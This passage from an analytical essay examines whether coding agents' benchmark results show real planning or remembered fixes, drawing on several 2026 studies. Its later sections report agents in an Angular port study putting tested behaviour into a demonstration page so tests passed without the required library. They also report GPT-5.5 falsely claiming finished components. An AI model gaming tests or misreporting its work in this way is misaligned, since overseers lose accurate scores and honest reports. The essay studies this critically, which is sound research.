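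Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 leaderboard entries. Of these, 2,184 (19.78 per cent) failed, with at least one failure in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which put it in fifth place.

Stronger tests can also be unfair, as Verified's own tests sometimes are. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests still required something specific to the gold patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. If we exclude the 53 tasks, the rejections fall to 1,683, or about 15 per cent of all the patches.

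Yu and colleagues call every rejected patch incorrect, but some of the rejections seem debatable. In one Django task, the developers changed how a program passes a database password to PostgreSQL, and their code converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five patches that lacked the conversion failed a new test that uses other kinds of value, such as a number. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A careful engineer might include the conversion anyway, but could also reasonably leave it out.

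A human baseline would help. The gold patch passes the new tests because the team designed them around it, but we don't know how often other engineers' fixes would pass. If one in ten of their fixes also failed, the agents' failure rate would look much less alarming.

Still, many of the rejected patches seem to have real faults. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of them and classed 47 as wrong in their logic and 35 as incomplete. (Their conference slides give 46 and 29.) The incomplete patches matter most to the question of planning, because they fix the main case and miss others. An agent that traced the bug through the code would have had a better chance of noticing those cases, but on the original tests it gets no more credit than an agent that fixed only the example in the issue.

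The problem persists on larger tasks. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The patches in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may differ for current models.

About four in five of the leading agent's passing solutions also passed the stronger tests, so weak tests undermine only some of the evidence that agents can repair code. The small size of the tasks and the success of fixed pipelines are more serious problems for the claim that the scores show planning.

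### Tasks that would need a plan

The most direct improvement would be to use a fixed pipeline as a control. Testers could run the same model in the pipeline and as an agent, with the same budget and strong tests, and look at the tasks that only the agent passes repeatedly. Being able to choose the next step probably helped the agent on those tasks.

Xia and colleagues found that about half of the Lite issues already point to the file that needs changing. When an issue gave some clue to the location, Agentless did about as well as the leading commercial agents, but the commercial agents did better when there was no clue. Some of them used stronger or undisclosed models, so their advantage may not come from planning. Still, planning could plausibly help an agent search without a starting point, because each thing it finds can change where it should look next.

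*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) goes further by making agents find the bug themselves in interactive software. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0 per cent of its 200 tasks, and in nearly all failures the agent failed the test for the bug rather than breaking working features. An agent could do well by choosing carefully what to try, or by trying everything. Grok 4.6 took 12 minutes per task on average and Qwen 3.8 Flash took 102, yet their scores differed by only 1.5 points. Some of the difference in time may be due to the speed of the models, but a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a search was well chosen or just long. A tight limit on the number of actions would make the choice of each action matter more.

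Longer patches are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Fixes in SWE-bench Pro are longer than those in Verified, but only the final code is scored, so an agent can make the edits in any order or all at once. Yang and colleagues argue that pipelines struggle when a task needs several rounds of changes, which is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

The order of steps matters when the agent can't undo the effects of a wrong one. Suppose `tickler` has to store its reminders in a new format while people are using it. The agent has to make the program read both formats, convert the stored reminders, check them and only then remove support for the old format. If it removes that support first, users miss reminders, and a later edit can't undo that. A grader could check the running program after every change instead of once at the end.

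Even then, the agent might be following a standard procedure for moving data, which it could know from training without having seen this task. A better version would include an obstacle that appears only halfway through. For example, some old reminders might have no time zone, so the agent can't convert them until it finds the zone elsewhere in the user's data. If the agent reorders its work to deal with this and loses no reminders, it is much less likely to have passed by following a designer's fixed sequence.

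## What evidence of planning does not rest on remembered answers?

An agent that plans a repair should behave differently from one that remembers the fix, and the difference should show in its trajectory, the full record of its actions and observations. In the `tickler` bug, a monthly reminder set for 31 January next fires on 3 March. An agent that doesn't know the fix has to search, and what it finds should narrow the search. If it prints the date that reaches the reminder code and the date is already wrong, it should look for the code that calculated the date rather than change the reminder code. It should also drop explanations that fail, such as a time-zone error when it gets the same wrong date in every time zone. Some of its steps should make sense only as preparation for later ones, such as saving a script that reproduces the bug so that it can rerun it after the edit.

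An agent that remembers the fix doesn't need to explore the code or run tests, though it may still do both. These steps could also come from habit, a routine that the agent learned in training, rather than from planning. An agent that explores, edits and tests in that order on every task, whatever it finds, is closer to a fixed pipeline than to a planner, even if it has never seen the fix.

A better test is to change the setting and see whether the agent adapts. Suppose a tester moves the fault from `roll_forward` into the reminder code and leaves the issue text unchanged. An agent that plans should trace the wrong date to its new source, while one that relies on memory should still edit `roll_forward`. The renaming experiments with SchrodingerRepo were a mild version of this test. They made agents explore much more, but they did not move the bug.

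### Orderly runs and lucky ones

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores how orderly agents' passing runs are. It uses 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all with the OpenHands scaffold. Forty-seven of the tasks had at least five passing runs, enough to compare with one another. Those 47 tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

A program labels each action as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping, based partly on what came before. For example, reading a file usually counts as exploring before the agent has edited it and as checking afterwards. The program then merges other passing runs on the same task into a map of routes that worked, and scores each run out of 100. A run gains points for covering steps on the map and going through the stages in a similar order. It loses points for going backwards and repeating edits blindly.

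By these scores, 20.2 per cent of the passes were "Ideal", 69.1 per cent "Solid" and 10.7 per cent, or 122 runs, "Lucky". The largest group of Lucky passes, 42 runs, came from agents that kept trying until something worked. These runs averaged 36 steps, about 20 of them wasted. Another 41 seemed to contain incomplete fixes that still passed the tests. In 15 cases the agent had found a valid but unusual solution, so "Lucky" is an unfair label for those.

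In one group of 19 runs, the agents averaged 3.2 steps and never checked the fix. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these runs, including six on a single scikit-learn task. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this behavior to overconfidence, but an agent that remembered the answer would also go to the right line, write the fix and stop. So would an agent facing an easy bug in an obvious location. The study doesn't test which explanation is right.

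These 19 runs are only 1.7 per cent of the passes. Rough estimates from the disguised repositories suggest that models solve 13 to 18 per cent of Verified tasks by recall. Those estimates are for different models, but if they are roughly right, most runs that depend on memory must look like ordinary repairs.

An orderly run is also weaker evidence of planning than the labels suggest. A run scores higher if it resembles other passing runs, and if several of those relied on memory, the map includes their shortcuts. A run also loses points when the agent goes back to exploring after a check. Going back is sometimes aimless, but it is also what an agent should do when a test rules out its first explanation. Repeated cycles of going back appeared in 48 per cent of the Ideal runs and 18 per cent of the Lucky ones, probably because many of the Lucky runs were too short to have any.

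The score is related to success. Failing runs looped more often than passing ones (44.5 against 33.6 per cent) and wasted more steps each time. But an agent may avoid looping because it plans well, remembers the answer or has an easy task.

### Reading the code that the fix depends on

If an agent works out a fix from the repository, it should read the code that the fix depends on. *ContextBench* (2026) tests whether agents do this on 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. It favours tasks that few agents had solved or whose fixes touch several distant parts of the code.

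Experienced developers started from the reference fix for each task and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on. They marked only the code an engineer would need. To check their selection, they gave it to a model such as GPT-5 with no other code. If any of several attempts passed the tests, they accepted the selection as sufficient, and a second developer then trimmed it. When the model kept failing on a task, three developers compared their selections and agreed on one.

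The agents worked in the full repository while a program recorded what they read. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. The table compares those lists line by line with the developers' selections, for four models using mini-SWE-agent on a subset of 500 tasks.

| Model | Needed lines that the agent listed (%) | Listed lines that were needed (%) | Tasks resolved (%) |
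|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 52.9 | 36.4 |

Of the four models, the two that listed more of the needed code also resolved more tasks. We would expect this if agents build their fixes from what they read, but four models are too few to establish a trend. A stronger model may also be better at both finding code and fixing it.

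The models searched in very different ways. GPT-5 read code about six times per task, 119 lines at a time, while Devstral 2 read 22 times, 12 lines at a time. Both can be sensible ways to search. But all four models found needed code and then left some of it out of their final lists. This is more of a problem for a claim about planning, because an agent with a good plan should keep track of what the next step requires. On the benchmark's measure, the loss was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. However, the lists are the agents' own reports, and a model may use a function in its patch without listing it.

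An agent that passes without opening code that its fix depends on must have guessed or remembered something. *ContextBench* reports averages that don't show how often this happens, and it would be more informative about memory if it separated the passes by what the agent had read. It does show that even on these harder tasks, GPT-5 gained only two to six percentage points when it could choose its own steps. The model resolved 45.2 per cent of the tasks in Agentless, the fixed pipeline, and between 47.2 and 51.2 per cent in four scaffolds that let it choose.

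*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the relevant files, without asking them to write a patch. An agent might have to find the test for a piece of code, or the code behind an error trace. On 287 problems, agents opened no correct file in 27 to 35 per cent of cases. In a follow-up on 45 problems, which the researchers describe as a pilot and ran only once per case, they gave the agent some files at the start. When these files came from a search tool, the agent explored less afterwards and ended up with a better set of files than when they were irrelevant files picked at random. What the agent had already seen therefore affected how much more it looked for, which is one effect we would expect if agents plan.

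### Tests that agents write for themselves

Writing a test before or after an edit looks like planning, because the test is useful only for what the agent does next. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents write tests and whether doing so helps. It starts with 3,000 public runs, in which six models each attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with mini-SWE-agent. The mini-SWE-agent prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves other testing decisions to the model.

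Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file on 83.6 per cent of the tasks and resolved 74.4 per cent. GPT-5.2 wrote one on 2.4 per cent and resolved 71.8 per cent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files on almost every task and resolved 63.4 per cent. An agent can evidently score highly without writing test files, although GPT-5.2 may have checked its work with the project's own tests or with short commands that the count leaves out.

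The test files look more like tools for investigation than final checks. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per task that print a value from the running program and only five that check a value automatically. An agent would print a value to find out that the date is wrong before it reaches the reminder code. The models that wrote tests ran them an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed to solve, compared with 4.8 times on tasks they solved. They seem to have kept investigating when a problem was hard, though this didn't always help.

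The researchers then changed the prompt for four models and ran the 500 tasks again. (This appears to be the experiment behind the 2.6-point limit quoted in *Inside the Scaffold*.)

| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks where the model changed its behaviour as asked (%) | Tasks resolved before | Tasks resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2 | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8 | 371 | 366 |
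| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0 | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6 | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Kimi's score was nearly the same with 49 per cent fewer input tokens, which suggests that much of its testing added little on these tasks. But a loss could still be real, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for Kimi runs from a drop of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Some of the new runs also used a different version of the scaffold or a different route to the model.

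With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so its total stayed the same. Each prompt had only one run per task, so we can't tell how many of these changes came from testing and how many would have happened on any second attempt.

This experiment weakens the idea that a visible test indicates a plan that affects the outcome. It doesn't show that agents ignore their test results. Finding out whether they do would require tracing individual test results to the next edit, which Chen, Peng and colleagues leave for future work.

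### Agents with someone else's plan

Testers can also give an agent a plan and see what it does with it. In Carlsmith's terms, an agent that follows the plan would show that it can execute a plan, but not that it can make one. If it ignores the plan and fails, that would be evidence against both abilities. If it ignores the plan and succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have had a better plan, a habit that works on most bugs, or a remembered answer. The best evidence of planning would come from an agent that follows the plan until it finds something the plan didn't allow for, then changes the remaining steps and succeeds.

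*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports the largest study of this kind, with 21,120 runs of SWE-agent. Four models attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro under eight variations of the plan. The agent resolved more tasks with the standard plan than with no plan, but did worse with a poor plan than with none. Periodic reminders of the standard plan reduced violations and improved results.

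On average, the agents did worse when given a bad plan. If they had passed mainly by recalling fixes, the plan should have made little difference, so this is some evidence that they don't rely on recall alone. It also suggests that they judge plans poorly, since an agent that could check a plan against what it found in the repository should have dropped or repaired a bad one. But they may have recognized that the plan was bad and followed it because they were instructed to, which we can't tell from the resolve rate.

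Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that agents given no plan in the prompt fell back on routines learned in training. These routines were often incomplete, and the agents applied them inconsistently. This fits the habit explanation, which would also explain why a reminder helps, because the agent doesn't reliably keep track of where it is in a longer sequence.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that intervened when SWE-agent broke its plan or began to go back and forth between the same steps. The monitor discarded the latest step and told the agent what was wrong. On tasks where these problems recurred, resolve rates rose by 6.9 to 23.5 per cent. Agents stopped going back and forth more readily than they returned to the plan, perhaps because they treated the work as already finished. Part of the gain should be attributed to the monitor, because it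 detected mistakes that the agent had missed.

Outside benchmarks, agents follow written instructions unevenly. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions in projects' guidance files with the changes agents later made to those projects. Average compliance was 59.8 per cent, but agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never. Agents may have done the same thing without the instruction, so even full compliance has to be compared with the behaviour of agents that never received it.

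### Work other than fixing bugs

Bug fixes are easy to grade, but the fixed pipelines show that many of them need little planning. *SWE Atlas* has 284 tasks of three other kinds from 18 repositories: 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 requests to write tests, and 70 requests to refactor code (change its structure without changing what it does). Software engineers wrote new instructions for all the tasks.

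GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold did best, passing 43.5 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 41.9 per cent. Both passed all three attempts on only 29.2 per cent of the tasks. These results are well below the same generation's scores on Verified, but the gap isn't a direct measure of less planning, because the grading is also much stricter. In addition to the tests, a language model checks each answer against criteria that the engineers wrote, and an attempt fails if it misses any of the mandatory ones. If only the tests had counted, the models would have passed between 60 and 80 per cent of the refactoring tasks.

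The questions are the most useful part for separating planning from memory, because many are about what the program does when it runs. One is about SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service that sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two contacts that shared a reply address, and sent four test replies, recording which user received each one. After it deleted one of the contacts, a reply went to a different user. The agent might have remembered the cause, but it couldn't have remembered results from a database it had just created.

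This is a good example of steps that prepare for later ones. It would also have counted for nothing in the score, because GPT-5.4 never tried a reply that matched no contact, and that was one of the mandatory criteria. A pass rate can therefore miss evidence of planning as well as exaggerate it. (The researchers chose the example, and they don't say how often agents work this way.)

In other cases the agents didn't choose the step the task needed. Lack of evidence from a running program accounted for 46 per cent of the criteria that the leading Claude models failed. The models had explained the code when the question required them to observe it running.

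Some of the plan also came from the prompt. For the questions, it includes instructions to explore the repository, read the relevant code, run scripts if necessary and then combine the findings. The agent must still choose the experiment, which is the harder part. For 64 per cent of the refactoring tasks, the instructions specify the new code's interface, so the engineers made some of the main design decisions in advance.

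A refactoring task from k6, a tool for testing websites under load, required coordinated changes. The agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single method that returns a stored result when called again, then remove the old code. Claude Opus 4.7 did this and updated the code that had used the old procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the old methods in place, and its new method ran the source again on every call instead of returning a stored result. Models generally did worse as refactorings grew, though they improved slightly on the very largest, many of which were mass renames.

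The comparison with the developers' own solutions already suggests that word-for-word recall is unlikely, at least for the test-writing tasks. But the agents had internet access, and the researchers found that two models looked for code on GitHub in four of 210 attempts. All four attempts failed.

### Long projects without a finished solution to copy

A large new project may have no published solution to recall. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described using AI agents to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port involved 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. One engineer supervised the work, which used about 50 workflows.

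No model could have memorized a Rust version of Bun, because none existed before the port. Nobody could write half a million lines in one go from a short prompt either, so something had to divide the work and keep the parts consistent. But much of the plan was available from the start, because the Zig code already fixed what the program should do and how its parts fit together. The agents could also check their work against the old program's behaviour, and the workflows and the supervising engineer supplied more of the structure. The port is good evidence that agents can carry out a large plan with help, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun or organized the port alone.

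In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied a much smaller port under controlled conditions. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a working data table written with React, a framework for building web pages, and asked for the same table as a reusable library in another framework, Angular. The instructions specified which kinds of component to use for sorting, selecting and resizing. They ran each model nine times. In three runs, the agent had no access to their 222 tests. In the other six, it could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code.

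Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. In the 11 runs where the agents used the tests, they passed 221 or 222. But the tests ran on a demonstration page, and in seven of those runs the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the page. The corresponding part of the library was missing or unused.

To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one of GPT-5.5's runs, but 12 failed in one of Claude's, where the page did use the library. An agent could score 222 with either result, so the score could not show whether the agent had done its assigned task.

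Ma and colleagues argue that memory can't explain the scores, because no exact Angular version of this table existed for a model to learn. The models are therefore unlikely to have recalled a complete solution, but they must have seen many other Angular tables, and the agents could search the web. The agents could also see from the names of the failing tests what to work on next. An agent could get from 150 to 222 by fixing one named failure after another, without planning more than one step ahead.

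METR's time horizons raise the same question about much longer tasks. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but a later correction lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. It also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

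A model that finishes a 16-hour task has probably done more than recite a short fix, but the number of hours doesn't show how much planning the task requires. A person could spend 16 hours on one chain of decisions in which each depends on the last, or on 30 small repairs in any order. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon by the number of actions it requires in sequence, which is closer to what matters for planning. They treat METR's trend as a measurement and not a law, because it is unclear whether tasks are comparable across generations of models or whether the results carry over to messier work.

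They also don't show how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, which may store notes, retry failed steps or divide the work among several agents. A horizon doesn't show how the agent succeeded. An agent that satisfies the grader without doing the work, as some did with the Angular table, would appear to have a longer horizon.

### What agents write and what they do

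Agents often write down a plan before they act, but the plan may not determine their actions, so it isn't direct evidence of planning. A model could choose an edit because the fix is familiar and write a sensible explanation for it.

The Angular runs show why an agent's own account is not reliable evidence that it carried out the original plan. In one, GPT-5.5 reported that it had delivered reusable table components with sorting, selection and resizing, but it had written everything in one 1,758-line file with no library. In another, it declared a component library complete although three of the four parts that Ma and colleagues examined were missing.

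The agents were sometimes more accurate in what they wrote while working. The agent that wrote that second report had earlier said it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and it roughly did so. Agents that never ran the tests wrote about making reusable pieces, and they built libraries. These quotations were selected from summaries of the models' reasoning, so they show that stated intentions can match actions, but not how often they do.

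The best reply to the objection relies on the agent's actions instead of its written reasoning. If testers change the environment and the agent adapts its actions, that is evidence of planning whatever the agent wrote. In the Angular port, the task, the React code and the model stayed the same, but many of the agents built something different when they could see the tests. This fits Carlsmith's definition, which requires actions to depend on their likely results, even if the agents seem to have aimed at passing the tests when they were told to build a library.

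That comparison has flaws. The agents without tests built no demonstration page, so they had nowhere else to put the behaviour. Ma and colleagues also changed some of the instructions as well as the access, and they ran each model only three times under each condition. An agent that reacts to each failed test in turn would also show the same sensitivity as one that thinks several steps ahead.

Process scores will also become less useful if developers train on them. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their process score as a training reward, which could teach a model to produce orderly runs whether or not it needs the steps. Chen, Wang and Qu warn more generally about training and evaluating agents with measures that share the same assumptions.

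A test that changes what the agent finds during a run would be harder to pass by habit. Testers could prepare two copies of a repository that look the same until the agent runs a particular check, which points to a different cause of the bug in each copy. An agent that recalls a fix or follows a routine should make the same edit in both, while one that uses the result to decide what to do next should edit different files. Testers could see this from the edits without reading the agent's reasoning.
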